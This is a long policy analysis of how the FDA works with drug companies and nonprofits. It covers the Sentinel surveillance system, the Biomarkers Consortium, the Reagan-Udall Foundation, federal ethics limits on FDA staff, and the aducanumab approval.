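An obvious criticism of the system is that it has led to few decisions for its size. In FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), minutes of a meeting with industry on 4 December, the agency counted 784 analyses completed since 2016. They had contributed to 12 drug label changes, four public safety warnings and the withdrawal of one product. Even if none of these overlap, that is one action for every 46 analyses.

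The comparison is a little unfair, because one study can involve several analyses, and many analyses only count how many people take a drug. Counting by study gives a better picture. The Sentinel Operations Center lists 86 studies from 2022 to 2024, and their results included four label changes and one withdrawal. In another 17, the FDA concluded that it did not need to act, partly because of the analyses.

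The FDA's best reply is that a finding of no extra risk is also useful. An early report from a small registry had suggested that babies exposed in the womb to the wakefulness drugs modafinil and armodafinil had more heart defects than usual, but the FDA's Sentinel analyses found no such link. Other Sentinel queries helped the agency relax its rules on clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia that can destroy white blood cells. Since 2015, a programme had required proof of regular blood tests before patients could get the drug. The FDA ended the programme in June 2025 after Sentinel analyses of how patients used clozapine and how often their blood counts fell, along with other evidence.

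Sentinel has also contributed to new warnings. After a published case of dangerously low blood sugar in a baby taking a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, the FDA used Sentinel to measure how many children took these drugs and how often they developed low blood sugar. It combined these results with poison-centre data and other reports and added a warning to the whole class.

OMOP set out to measure how well analyses detect real harms, which affects how much a reassuring result can be trusted. The FDA has been slow to build such checks into Sentinel. According to the FDA's November 2025 minutes, two projects on negative controls were still running and were due to finish by the end of fiscal 2027.

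Since 2022 the FDA has also searched for side effects that nobody suspected, using software that scans thousands of diagnoses for any that are unusually common among a drug's users. For the diabetes drug semaglutide, the software flagged nausea and weight loss, which doctors already knew about. For the migraine drug erenumab, it flagged constipation but also sepsis, cough and COVID-19, and the FDA took no further action on those. By the end of 2024, only two alerts from such searches had gone on to the formal process for new safety signals, and the FDA closed both at the first stage. This may mean that trials had already found the important risks of the drugs the FDA chose. These results are weak evidence of how the software would do with a drug like Vioxx.

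Drug companies also complain that, as Sentinel grew, it replaced fewer of the studies they must do on approved drugs than they had expected. The FDA can order a company to do such a study only when Sentinel and voluntary reports are not enough. By the end of 2024 the FDA had judged Sentinel good enough for 26 serious risks, involving 11 drugs, but between 2022 and 2024 it judged Sentinel inadequate for 134 safety concerns. The Sentinel Operations Center gives the reasons for these judgments of inadequacy, except for concerns about unexpected problems in pregnancy, and a concern could have more than one.

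| Why Sentinel could not study the concern | Number of concerns |
|---|---|
| Claims lacked clinical details, such as measurements | 60 |
| Billing codes could not identify the condition | 43 |
| Nobody had checked the codes against medical records | 25 |
| The answer was in doctors' written notes | 25 |
| Patients' records did not cover enough time | 25 |
| The study needed a link to other data | 21 |
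| Claims missed medicines sold without a prescription | 9 |
| Too few patients | 3 |

When the FDA's system for detecting drug side effects fell short, the cause was almost never too few patients. Congress set its targets in numbers of patients, and the FDA met them with insurance claims, which are plentiful but contain little information about a patient's condition. To add detail, the agency has built a second network that links claims to medical records for more than 25 million people. Because it is smaller, it will not be able to support some studies of rare side effects.

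### Research with companies, surveillance without them

| | OMOP | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn which methods give reliable answers | To answer the FDA's questions about particular drugs |
| Money | Drug companies | Taxes and drug companies' fees to the FDA |
| FDA's role | Chaired the board | Chooses the questions and reviews all the work |
| Drug companies' role | Partners in the research | No control over the queries |
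| Data holders | Owners of ten databases in the first experiment | Insurers and health systems under contract |
| Results | Public methods and software | Reports to the FDA, which publishes them |

The FDA needed drug companies for OMOP because they had the money and the statisticians, and because they would find it harder to dispute a method they had tested themselves. It did not need their cooperation for Sentinel because the records are held by insurers, which do not make the drugs. The FDA could pay insurers for access and investigate a product without its maker's consent. This independence also leaves outsiders little chance to test the system with their own questions. Sentinel has no mechanism for collaborations proposed by independent researchers, and in December 2025 drug companies were still asking for more access to its data.

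The FDA now plans to give up the distributed design. In November 2025, it told companies that the next version, Sentinel 3.0, would hold the data on a central platform that staff across the agency could use. FDA's *Draft Request for Proposal_Sentinel 3.0_Tiers 1-6* describes one contractor that would acquire and license health data, and another that would run a government-owned platform. The agency also proposed hiring ten staff to run analyses that contractors now run. These changes would probably make queries quicker, but insurers agreed to take part in Sentinel on the understanding that they would keep their members' records, and some may not want to license them to a broker.

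The move has already outlasted the old contracts. In March 2026 the FDA gave Harvard Pilgrim a bridge contract worth up to $31.7 million without competition, according to HigherGov's *Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* (2026). It covers running the present system until September 2026, with an option for another year. The draft fee agreement of August 2026 would pay for the data, tools and staff training that Sentinel 3.0 needs, Arnold & Porter reported, although the FDA had told companies it wanted money only to maintain Sentinel's existing abilities.

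## How do two foundations created by Congress convene companies differently?

Two charities that Congress created ran much of the joint research on drug surveillance. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH) managed OMOP, and the Reagan-Udall Foundation for the FDA took over OMOP's research in 2013. Both can accept drug company money for work that a government agency wants done, but they otherwise have little in common. FNIH runs a consortium that tests biomarkers, much as C-Path does. The Reagan-Udall Foundation mostly holds meetings, writes reports and carries out studies for the FDA or for companies.

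### The Biomarkers Consortium

FNIH launched the Biomarkers Consortium in October 2006, seven months after the FDA announced C-Path's safety consortium. FNIH lists the other founders as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the FDA and the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug industry's trade body. The FDA took part under its Critical Path Initiative, according to the NIH's *Partnership Examples*. C-Path's consortium had started its work in rats, but the Biomarkers Consortium's partners planned to design and run clinical studies to validate markers, as Anna Barker of the National Cancer Institute explained in *The Biomarkers Consortium*.

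In *Critical Biomarkers Emerging From 'Not-So-Sexy' Science* (Borfitz, 2019), Joseph Menetski, who later led the consortium, explained why it appeals to regulators. He said the FDA makes better decisions if five companies bring it the same biomarker than if they bring five different ones. A company benefits too, because reviewers at the FDA will probably have seen the marker before.

The consortium has three layers. Slides by its director, Wholley (2010), in *Precompetitive Collaboration in Biomedicine* and elsewhere, show an executive committee at the top, then four steering committees (for cancer, metabolic disorders, inflammation and immunity, and neuroscience), then project teams. In one list in Wholley's slides, the executive committee had three members from the FDA, including Janet Woodcock, three from the NIH and four from industry, representing Eli Lilly, Merck, Johnson & Johnson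 and the biotechnology trade body. The agency that runs Medicare and FNIH's own board also had seats.

A project goes through these layers roughly as follows:

1. A company, academic or government scientist proposes a marker and a question about it.
2. The steering committee for that field decides whether the idea is scientifically sound and whether rivals could work on it together.
3. A project team, with members from companies, government and universities, writes a plan and a budget.
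4. The executive committee approves the plan.
5. FNIH raises the money from companies and others who want to take part, and signs the contracts.
6. The team does the work and publishes the results for anyone to use.

C-Path's members pay to belong to a continuing consortium, whereas FNIH raises money one project at a time. FNIH's approach suits a company that cares about diabetes but not cancer. However, it leaves FNIH with little money for a sound idea that nobody wants to fund, and it does not solve the free-rider problem. A company that pays does get a say in the design, which may be valuable if its drug will later depend on the marker.

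### Pooling four companies' diabetes trials

One of the first projects studied whether a blood test for adiponectin, a hormone that fat cells release, could show early that a diabetes drug was working. Researchers had noticed that adiponectin rose in patients taking PPAR agonists, drugs that make the body respond better to insulin. Doctors judge diabetes drugs mainly by HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, so a trial takes months to show the full effect. If adiponectin rose within weeks in the patients who would later improve, a company could choose its dose, or drop a weak compound, much sooner.

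One company's trials could not settle whether adiponectin predicts how patients respond to PPAR agonists in general, because a link that held for its own compound might not hold for a rival's. Four companies therefore pooled blinded records from earlier trials, covering about 2,700 patients. Wagner and colleagues reported in 2009 that adiponectin rose after six to eight weeks on a PPAR agonist and that the rise predicted a later fall in HbA1c. Adiponectin did not rise in patients taking metformin, which works differently.

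Pooling also made the estimates more precise. If the four companies had contributed equally, each would have had about 675 patients. Suppose one company found that HbA1c fell by 0.2 points more in patients whose adiponectin had risen, with a standard error of 0.12. The 95% confidence interval would run from −0.04 to 0.44, so the company could not rule out that there was no link. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so four times as many patients would halve it to 0.06. The same difference would then have an interval from 0.08 to 0.32, which excludes zero. (The 0.2 and the 0.12 are invented.)

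The project was cheap because the companies had already run and paid for the trials. The FDA's earlier work on HIV had similarly relied on companies pooling existing data to test a surrogate endpoint. Participating in the project also carried little commercial risk. No company had to reveal a failed compound's toxicity, and one whose drug did not raise adiponectin would have learned something useful in private.

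The result was less useful than it might have been because the industry was losing interest in PPAR agonists after researchers linked one of them, GlaxoSmithKline's Avandia, to heart attacks in 2007. Adiponectin could predict whether such a drug would lower blood sugar, but not whether it was safe for the heart. The FDA has not qualified adiponectin as a biomarker. The project's more lasting result was probably to show that rival companies would share patient-level trial data for a joint analysis.

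### The kidney panel

C-Path's safety consortium had won acceptance of seven kidney markers in rats in 2008, but the FDA had declined to qualify them for routine use in patients. To go further, the companies needed studies in people, which the Biomarkers Consortium existed to organise. The two consortia made a joint submission that compared healthy volunteers with cancer patients who had received cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that damages the kidney.

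In 2018 the FDA qualified a panel of six proteins in urine: clusterin, cystatin C, KIM-1, NAG, NGAL and osteopontin. Companies may use it alongside the standard tests in Phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers when they already have reason to suspect that a drug injures the kidney's tubules. The panel's result is a single number for a group of volunteers, the geometric mean of the markers' changes from their starting levels.

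A geometric mean multiplies the six ratios and takes the sixth root. Suppose the markers rise to 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.1 times their starting levels. The product is 5.77 and its sixth root is 1.34. If one marker triples while the other five stay the same, the result is only 1.20. The panel therefore gives more weight to a modest rise in every marker, which an injured kidney would tend to produce, than to a large jump in one, which could easily be a fluke.

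Even with two consortia and the FDA's support, the human decision came ten years after the rat one. The context of use was still narrow, since the FDA qualified the panel for early trials and not for monitoring patients in ordinary care. Neither group had an obvious way to get the human qualification alone. C-Path's consortium knew the markers and the companies' laboratories, while FNIH could raise money for clinical work and had NIH scientists close at hand.

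NIH Record's *Celebrating Two Decades of Biomarker Innovation* credits the Biomarkers Consortium with 35 validated methods, materials or measures, 26 therapeutics "advanced" with their help, support for 10 FDA guidance documents and more than 200 publications. These figures come from one of the consortium's founding partners, and "advanced" could mean anything from a better-designed trial to an approval. The FDA had qualified only 20 tools from all applicants by January 2026, so at least 15 of the 35 had not been formally qualified, though they may still have been useful. The consortium usually produces published findings that companies can cite to reviewers of their own drugs.

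### A foundation for the FDA

Congress created the Reagan-Udall Foundation in the same 2007 act that gave the FDA new powers after Vioxx. The U.S. Code's *Establishment and functions of the Foundation* makes it a nonprofit corporation, not a government agency. The foundation must identify unmet needs in the development and safety of products the FDA regulates, taking the agency's Critical Path reports into account, and may award grants to universities, companies and the FDA itself.

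The law sets detailed rules for the Reagan-Udall Foundation's board but not for C-Path's. Four health officials, including the FDA commissioner and the NIH director, had to choose the first 14 voting members, nine from a list drawn up by the National Academy of Sciences and five from nominations by patient groups, professional societies and trade associations. The 14 had to include four representatives of industry, three of academic research, two of patients or consumers and one of health care providers. The other four needed only relevant expertise. The commissioner and the NIH director stayed on without a vote, and the appointed members now fill vacancies themselves. Federal employees may help the foundation but may not direct or control it.

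In 2016 Congress let the Reagan-Udall Foundation's board grow, as long as industry representatives hold no more than 30% of the votes. The foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 16 voting members, including people from Takeda, PepsiCo, Apple and the diagnostics company Veracyte. If all four count as industry representatives, they hold 25% of the votes. Several other members run consultancies or practise law, and the report does not name their clients, so more than four members may have ties to industry.

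### Why Congress withheld the money

The act told the FDA to give the foundation between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year. Representative Rosa DeLauro, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the FDA's budget, wrote to Commissioner Andrew von Eschenbach on 1 November 2007 asking him to stop setting it up. According to Medtech Insight's *Reagan-Udall pushback* (2007), she feared that research with the foundation's endorsement would put enormous pressure on FDA staff. The Pink Sheet's *Congressional obstacle for Reagan-Udall Foundation* reported a broader objection, that Critical Path work could lead the FDA to lower its standards of evidence for approving products. She wanted safeguards against industry influence before the FDA transferred any money.

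The FDA announced the Reagan-Udall Foundation's board on 15 November. Its members included Tachi Yamada, who ran the Gates Foundation's global health programme and had been head of research at GlaxoSmithKline. The same day, the Senate Finance Committee published a report on claims that GlaxoSmithKline had intimidated a researcher who questioned the safety of Avandia. The report reviewed emails from Yamada and raised concerns about the company's leadership, according to In Vivo Blog (2008). BioCentury's *House seeks to block Reagan-Udall funding* (2007) reported that DeLauro asked the FDA to investigate the appointment. The spending law that President Bush signed on 26 December barred the agency from giving the foundation any money.

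In Vivo Blog argued that more was at stake than one small charity. The FDA was leaning towards having the foundation build Sentinel, the agency's new system for detecting side effects, and drug companies hoped this would give them a say in its design. Senator Grassley thought the companies should have no role in analysing Medicare claims. In the end, the companies got no control over Sentinel's queries.

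Pharmaceutical Executive compared DeLauro's concern to the Tobacco Institute, through which cigarette makers paid for research disputing the dangers of smoking. The comparison is unfair to the foundation's governance, since cigarette makers controlled the Tobacco Institute and industry had only four of the 14 votes on the new board. It is fairer about money, because the law set no ceiling on company donations and let the board write the policy for accepting them.

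The ban was still in force in the 2011 spending law, according to the Alliance for Stronger FDA's *Funding for the Reagan-Udall Foundation* (2011). KCUR's *FDA To Fund Controversial Research Foundation* (2012) reports that the ban left the foundation with no office and no full-time staff. Board members raised only $64,000 from medical groups and gave their own money. In 2010 they accepted $150,000 from the PhRMA Foundation, a charity that drug companies fund, and used it to hire their director full time.

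The Reagan-Udall Foundation had said it would not take industry money for its core costs. Its director, Jane Reese-Coulbourne, said the board had examined the PhRMA Foundation's record and was confident that the grant came with no influence. Garry Neil, a Johnson & Johnson executive, defended the grant by saying that the money, once given, belonged to a nonprofit. Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, a consumer group, replied that one could hardly expect such a charity to act against its funders' interests. Neil chaired the PhRMA Foundation's board and sat on Reagan-Udall's, and Wholley's slides also list him on the executive committee of the Biomarkers Consortium.

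Congress had tried to keep industry from influencing the Reagan-Udall Foundation, but withholding public money left it more dependent on industry. DeLauro could answer that she had asked for safeguards first, and that the board should have waited for them. But the foundation did lose time. C-Path, which had its Arizona money, announced its first consortium within months of signing with the FDA. Reagan-Udall received its first FDA money, $900,000, in June 2012, according to BioCentury's *Reagan-Udall finally receives FDA funding* (2012), nearly five years after Congress created it.

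Francesca Grifo of the Union of Concerned Scientists told KCUR that the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also have foundations, but that they are research agencies, whereas the FDA makes decisions about companies' products. By her reasoning, the Biomarkers Consortium deserved some of the same scrutiny, because its executive committee included both FDA officials and drug company representatives.

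### What it does now

The foundation remains small. It took in $8.8 million in 2025, less than a fifth of C-Path's revenue, and spent slightly more than that.

| Source of the foundation's 2025 revenue | Share |
|---|---|
| Drug companies, for safety studies that the FDA requires of them | 39% |
| Other projects and dinner sponsorship from regulated companies | 7% |
| FDA grants for projects | 28% |
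| FDA's yearly transfer under the 2007 act | 14% |
| Nonprofits, unregulated companies and investments | 12% |

Regulated companies therefore paid 46% and the FDA 42%. Most of the companies' money went through the foundation's IMEDS programme to studies that the FDA had ordered or European regulators wanted. In 2025 these covered a Merck diabetes drug and the use of an AbbVie drug in pregnancy. A company would presumably like a reassuring answer from a study it has to pay for, but the foundation must report the results to regulators who can check them.

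Company funding for roundtables is harder to defend, even though the sums are small. BeOne, Jazz, Lilly and Merck paid for a discussion of how to make cancer trials more efficient, and the participants recommended changes to regulation and to how companies run their trials. PhRMA helped pay for a fellow who works alongside FDA staff. The foundation responds that its board reviews every donation above $250 and rejects those that create a conflict of interest.

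Much of the rest of its work comes from the FDA and has little to do with the Critical Path Initiative. In 2025 it brought nearly 200 people together to write a plan for safer fruit and vegetables, ran four roundtables on infant formula and studied how families store addiction medicines. It also held a public meeting on prescription fluoride for children, which drew more than 4,000 written comments. Some scientists at the meeting questioned whether the tablets were safe, while other scientists and parents defended them. The FDA has good reason to let another organization run such a meeting, because it must later decide the dispute.

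The FDA has also used the foundation to review its own programmes. In 2022 the commissioner asked for an outside review of the tobacco programme, and the foundation organised the expert panel. Its review of the food programme recommended restructuring and unifying it, and that December Congress told the FDA to "strongly consider" the advice, according to news items republished by the Reagan-Udall Foundation. The FDA now has a single Human Foods Program. Neither C-Path nor the Biomarkers Consortium does anything similar. The foundation gets two-fifths of its income from the FDA, which could discourage criticism, but it still recommended reorganising part of the agency.

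Von Eschenbach, the commissioner DeLauro wrote to in 2007, has since joined the board. In December 2025 the foundation gave its innovation award to C-Path at a dinner sponsored by Merck, Novartis, Johnson & Johnson and others that had helped found C-Path's safety consortium. The same people and companies are involved in all three organisations, and a conflict-of-interest policy in any one of them will not detect this overlap.

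### The 2026 agreement

On 31 March 2026 the FDA published notice RFA-FD-26-007, *Pathways for Regulatory Innovation and Strategic Modernization (PRISM)*. It offered one cooperative agreement, worth up to $1.3 million a year for up to five years, subject to yearly appropriations. Only the Reagan-Udall Foundation could apply. The work could include meetings, applied research and new methods, on subjects from the use of health records and AI in safety monitoring to food and nutrition. The notice also invited projects on what toxicology the FDA should expect before a drug's first trials, which was also a concern in 2004.

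Under the terms, FDA staff would help plan, carry out and evaluate the projects to keep them in line with the agency's goals, but the foundation would have primary responsibility. The foundation could not take part in regulatory decisions or give the FDA policy advice. The ban on policy advice would seem to rule out using this money for anything like the review of the food programme.

More important for the foundation's independence, every activity had to align with current executive orders and, where applicable, advance the president's policy priorities, or the application would receive no funding. In 2007, Congress had worried that companies would steer the foundation. It had also barred federal employees from controlling it, but a grant with this condition still lets an administration decide what the foundation may work on.

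### Which structure for which task?

| | Biomarkers Consortium | Reagan-Udall Foundation | C-Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal origin | Project of FNIH, a charity Congress created to support the NIH | Charity that Congress created in 2007 to support the FDA | Private nonprofit that the FDA may fund under the 2007 act |
| Who chooses its leaders | Agencies, companies and FNIH supply the executive committee | Health officials chose the first board, which now fills its own vacancies | The law sets no rules |
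| Who pays | Companies, charities and government, project by project | Regulated companies 46%, FDA 42% (2025) | FDA 43%, the rest from companies, foundations and others (fiscal 2025) |
| FDA's role | Founder, with seats on the executive committee | Funder and client; commissioner sits on the board without a vote | Largest funder and scientific adviser |
| Who holds the data | Varies by project; results are public | Insurers keep the records used in drug studies | C-Path |
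| Typical output | Published studies of biomarkers | Meetings, reports and required safety studies | Shared databases and tools for qualification |

The Biomarkers Consortium works best for a question that can be settled, such as whether adiponectin predicts blood sugar, particularly when the answer requires trials in people or pooled data from trials that companies have already run. The drawback is that the FDA helps choose projects whose results it may later have to judge, on a committee that includes drug companies. C-Path suits research that needs a permanent organization to hold competing companies' data, because the companies must trust whoever holds the records for a decade or more. But C-Path relies on the FDA for more money than the Reagan-Udall Foundation's entire budget.

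The Reagan-Udall Foundation seems the wrong body to ask for a new safety test. It has never had the necessary money or a permanent collection of company data, and after the 2007 dispute any test it endorsed would have met suspicion in Congress. It is better at things the FDA would find awkward to do itself, such as hosting a debate over fluoride or publishing criticism of the agency's management. For this work, people need to believe that the foundation is free to disagree with the FDA, more than they do for the work of the other two organisations. The conditions now attached to its federal funding make that harder to believe.

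## How far may a regulator go in working with the companies it regulates?

FDA officials chaired the board of OMOP, sat with drug executives on the committee that ran the Biomarkers Consortium, and still advise C-Path's consortia. The FDA can also refuse to let drug companies sell their drugs. The limits on how closely it may work with these companies come from several government-wide statutes and from its own policies.

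To see what each limit forbids, suppose ten drug companies and a nonprofit are testing a new urine marker of kidney injury and ask a toxicologist in the FDA's drug centre for advice.

### What the law forbids

Her own finances could bar her from taking part. Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for a government employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* counts "the rendering of advice" as taking part, so the ban applies even if she only advises. It also covers the financial interests of others, including her husband, her minor children and any company with which she is discussing a job, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994). If her husband owned a large block of shares in one of the ten companies,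 she could commit a crime by advising the consortium, even if her advice was sound.

The U.S. Code's chapter *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2012) also prohibits bribery, restricts what former officials may do for private clients, and allows only the government to pay federal employees' salaries. The consortium therefore cannot pay an FDA employee for the hours she spends on it.

Government-wide ethics rules let her accept only small gifts from a company the FDA regulates, generally worth up to $20 at a time and $50 a year. Health department rules also generally bar her from outside work for such a company. The drug centre's policy, FDA's *CDER Staff Participation in Public Private Partnerships and Consortia* (2017), requires a consortium's organiser to confirm that it understands the rules on gifts, speaking fees, travel and future jobs before the centre sends anyone to take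 part. If she writes an article or gives a speech about the marker, at work or in her own time, she must follow the review procedures in FDA (2026).

Nearly all federal employees are also barred from representing anyone on an application pending before the government, according to a drug centre policy (FDA, 1996). But outside experts who advise the centre part-time may sometimes sit with a company and speak for it in meetings with the agency. They must still avoid the appearance of a conflict.

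The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for the toxicologist to disclose companies' confidential information that she learned in her job, unless another law authorises it. Suppose that last year she reviewed a drug that injured kidneys without raising the new marker. She may not tell the ten companies about it, even if this would stop them from wasting millions of dollars. She can point out a general gap in their evidence, but if she presses the point too hard, the companies might guess why. The policy requires her to discuss with her supervisor what she can share before she joins the consortium.

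The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when a federal agency sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders to get the group's collective advice. The agency must give the group a charter, balance its membership, announce its meetings and generally open them to the public. The act would probably apply if the FDA itself called the ten companies together every month to agree on what kidney evidence the agency should require.

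A consortium run by a nonprofit generally falls outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act. In *Public Citizen v. United States Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Justice Department could consult an American Bar Association committee about potential judges without following the act, because the committee was a private body that the department did not manage. The Critical Path Institute (C-Path) is a less clear case, because the FDA's 2015 *Memorandum of Understanding* with C-Path described it as created by the University of Arizona and the FDA. C-Path could respond that its consortia produce data and tools, and that the FDA does not run them. Either way, the arrangement has a drawback for the public, because companies can discuss evidence with FDA staff in meetings that outsiders have no right to attend.

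Official committees have problems too. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the FDA had not finished its guidance on how it decides whether committee members have financial conflicts, more than 13 years after a law required the guidance.

The FDA's drug centre prohibits its staff from soliciting private funds, and its partners may not appear to solicit them on the government's behalf. An agency generally cannot add private money to its budget unless a law allows it, as one does for the fees that drug companies pay the FDA. Companies can instead give to the Reagan-Udall Foundation or pay C-Path, which must assure the FDA that no funder will influence the results.

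### How FDA scientists take part

The drug centre has a procedure for staying within these limits. The organiser, which must be a nonprofit outside the US government, submits a request, and the head of the centre must approve it before staff spend any time on the project. The toxicologist then becomes a liaison who attends meetings, explains regulations and describes issues reviewers are likely to care about. She takes no part in the consortium's financial or legal decisions and may not advise on any company's own drug. The organiser must publish the results and must not suggest that companies' fees buy access to the FDA or influence over it.

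Under an FDA regulation, an FDA employee's informal advice is only that employee's best judgment at the time and does not bind the agency. The FDA's memoranda with C-Path create no enforceable obligations either. A consortium that wants a ruling has to submit its evidence through the formal qualification procedure.

Companies most want to know whether the FDA will accept their test, and a liaison is not allowed to tell them. The policy forbids her to predict what reviewers will conclude, to judge whether the evidence is good enough for a regulatory decision, or to comment on documents the consortium plans to submit. In 2007, while the FDA was still reviewing the kidney markers, Woosley reported that its verbal feedback was "quite positive". A liaison who gave such feedback today would break the policy. She can still advise on study design, which the kidney consortium needed more than positive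 feedback.

### Can an adviser judge the result?

If the consortium submits its marker, the toxicologist may have to recuse herself from the review, the consortium or both. The policy does not make recusal automatic, so her superiors decide. They have a good reason to keep her on the review, because the FDA has few experts in kidney toxicity and she knows the weaknesses of the data. But she would be judging a study whose design she had discussed with the companies, and she might have to criticize her own advice.

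The FDA could usually avoid this by finding another reviewer. The roles are harder to separate higher up, because the head of the drug centre approves the staff's participation and also answers for the centre's decisions. Woodcock, for instance, promoted the kidney consortium whose markers she later accepted. In its open competition for nonprofit conveners, the FDA also expects to only advise on some projects but to work on others "in hands-on collaboration with the grantee".

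### Aducanumab

The FDA's work with Biogen on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, went far beyond what a liaison may do. The drug clears plaques of amyloid protein from the brain. In March 2019 Biogen stopped its two large trials because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. When the remaining data came in, one trial showed that patients on the drug declined more slowly, but the other, which had the same design, did not.

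That May, Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, discussed the results with Biogen's head of research at a conference and suggested a formal meeting. In June the two sides agreed to analyse the data together. Staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the Committee on Energy and Commerce later spent 18 months investigating what followed. In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), they counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive emails in the year from July 2019. The true total is unknown because the FDA had no clear record, and an FDA reviewer told the investigators that Biogen kept the records of the working group's meetings.

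The FDA's statisticians took part in the working group at first. They raised concerns about the analyses, and from about October 2019 they were no longer invited.

The FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for an advisory committee that met in November 2020. The agency had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. The statisticians learned of the document two or three days before their comments were due. In October the FDA asked Biogen to move an FDA-written paragraph into the company's section.

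The committee was not persuaded. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2025) lists the 11 members' votes.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the positive trial, on its own, give strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Did an earlier, smaller trial support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Did Biogen show strong evidence of an effect on amyloid plaques? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
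| Considering all the studies, was the positive trial primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

In April 2021 an internal FDA council also gave unfavourable feedback on ordinary approval. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen it would consider accelerated approval, which requires only an effect on a surrogate endpoint reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It approved the drug on 7 June because the drug reduced amyloid. The FDA had never asked the committee about accelerated approval, and three members resigned in protest. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies, and in 2024 the company announced it would stop selling the drug.

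The FDA reviewed its own conduct in 2021 and concluded that its joint document with Biogen was inappropriate because FDA staff disagreed about the data. It found the meetings before Biogen applied appropriate, given how badly patients needed a treatment. The House investigators objected that the FDA had agreed to the joint work before anyone had done the analyses that might justify it. Biogen said it stood by the integrity of its actions, according to *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal* in Becker's Hospital Review.

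After the invitations to the statisticians stopped, the remaining members settled the details of the analysis without the people most likely to find fault with it. That damage is clearer than any loss of judgment among the officials who worked closely with the company. Dunn led the joint work and then supported approval, while the statisticians outside the group opposed it. But the statisticians had objected before the invitations stopped, so the collaboration may not have changed anybody's mind.

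The inspector general looked for similar problems in 24 drugs that had received accelerated approval and found them in three. This result can't be used to estimate how common the problems are, because the office picked ten of the 24 drugs after people it interviewed had raised concerns about them. The FDA's files on aducanumab documented 13 meetings with Biogen. Only five were from the year in which House investigators counted more than 40 working group meetings. Across all 24 drugs, the office identified 152 meetings, 24% of which had no minutes or summary of their own.

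BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) described the HHS inspector general's findings as procedural anomalies without malfeasance or systemic problems. That is fair, though the inspector general did not assess whether the FDA's decisions were right. The FDA agreed to improve its records but rejected a recommendation to define which applications must go to its accelerated approval council, which Congress created in 2022. The inspector general closed that recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026.

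### One company's drug or everyone's test

The drug centre's policy allows staff to join only precompetitive work, which it defines as neither proprietary nor specific to a product, so that no participant gains more than another. The FDA's work with Biogen on aducanumab concerned a single proprietary drug. Only Biogen and its commercial partner stood to gain directly, and Biogen estimated that sales could peak at $18 billion a year. No rival was in the meetings to complain about special treatment. If the FDA had spent a year privately helping one member of the kidney consortium, 15 other companies would have had a motive to object. A mistake about the kidney markers would also have done less harm, because companies that used them still had to run the old tests. Approving aducanumab exposed patients to a drug with known safety risks and doubtful benefits.

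The difference is smaller when a decision about one drug becomes the standard for others. In 2016 the FDA gave accelerated approval to eteplirsen, a drug for the fatal muscle disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because it raised levels of the protein dystrophin. The review team thought the increase was too small to predict a benefit, and the advisory committee voted 8 to 6 that the evidence was insufficient. Woodcock, as head of the drug centre, decided to approve it, arguing partly that the company would otherwise lack the money to continue its research. An office director formally disputed the decision and complained that she had made clear she intended to approve the drug whatever the reviewers concluded. The commissioner upheld the approval and found her involvement appropriate.

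Between 2019 and 2021 the FDA approved three more Duchenne drugs on the same endpoint, dystrophin. A reviewer of one of them did not find clear evidence that the effect was large enough, but felt bound by the earlier approvals. A dispute about one drug had in effect led the FDA to accept dystrophin as an endpoint for the whole class, without the shared data that a consortium would have had to submit.

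The FDA came to accept amyloid as a surrogate in a similar way. It had not indicated before 2021 that it considered amyloid acceptable, and in January 2023 it approved a second Alzheimer's drug, lecanemab, on the same endpoint it had used for aducanumab. A later trial confirmed that lecanemab helps patients, so the FDA's judgment about amyloid looks better now than in 2021. But that trial does not show that aducanumab worked, and Biogen ended the trial that was meant to find out.

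Shared methods can also help mainly one company. If only one firm is developing a drug for a rare disease, a new endpoint for that disease mainly benefits that firm, even if many others attend the meetings. The number of participating companies is therefore a crude test of whether cooperation is safe. A better test is whether someone with access to the data would lose if the FDA were too lenient.

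### Capture, fees and the case for contact

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally get the regulation they want because each company has far more at stake than any single member of the public.

Critics of the FDA, Goozner among them, usually point to the fees companies pay it and the review deadlines that come with those fees. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, the harm comes from rushing, and an agency funded entirely by taxes could face the same deadlines. The steady withdrawal rate that Kweder cited to the Senate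 also counts against the critics' case.

The inspector general's work on accelerated approval gives critics stronger evidence. More than a third of the applications with unfinished confirmatory trials had passed their original completion dates, and Medicare and Medicaid spent over $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials. Some of the delay came from the FDA's weak legal powers. Congress gave the agency authority to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval only in December 2022. The FDA also fought to withdraw a drug for preventing premature birth, whose confirmatory trial had failed in 2019, which a captured agency would have been unlikely to do. The manufacturer demanded a hearing, and the drug stayed on sale until 2023.

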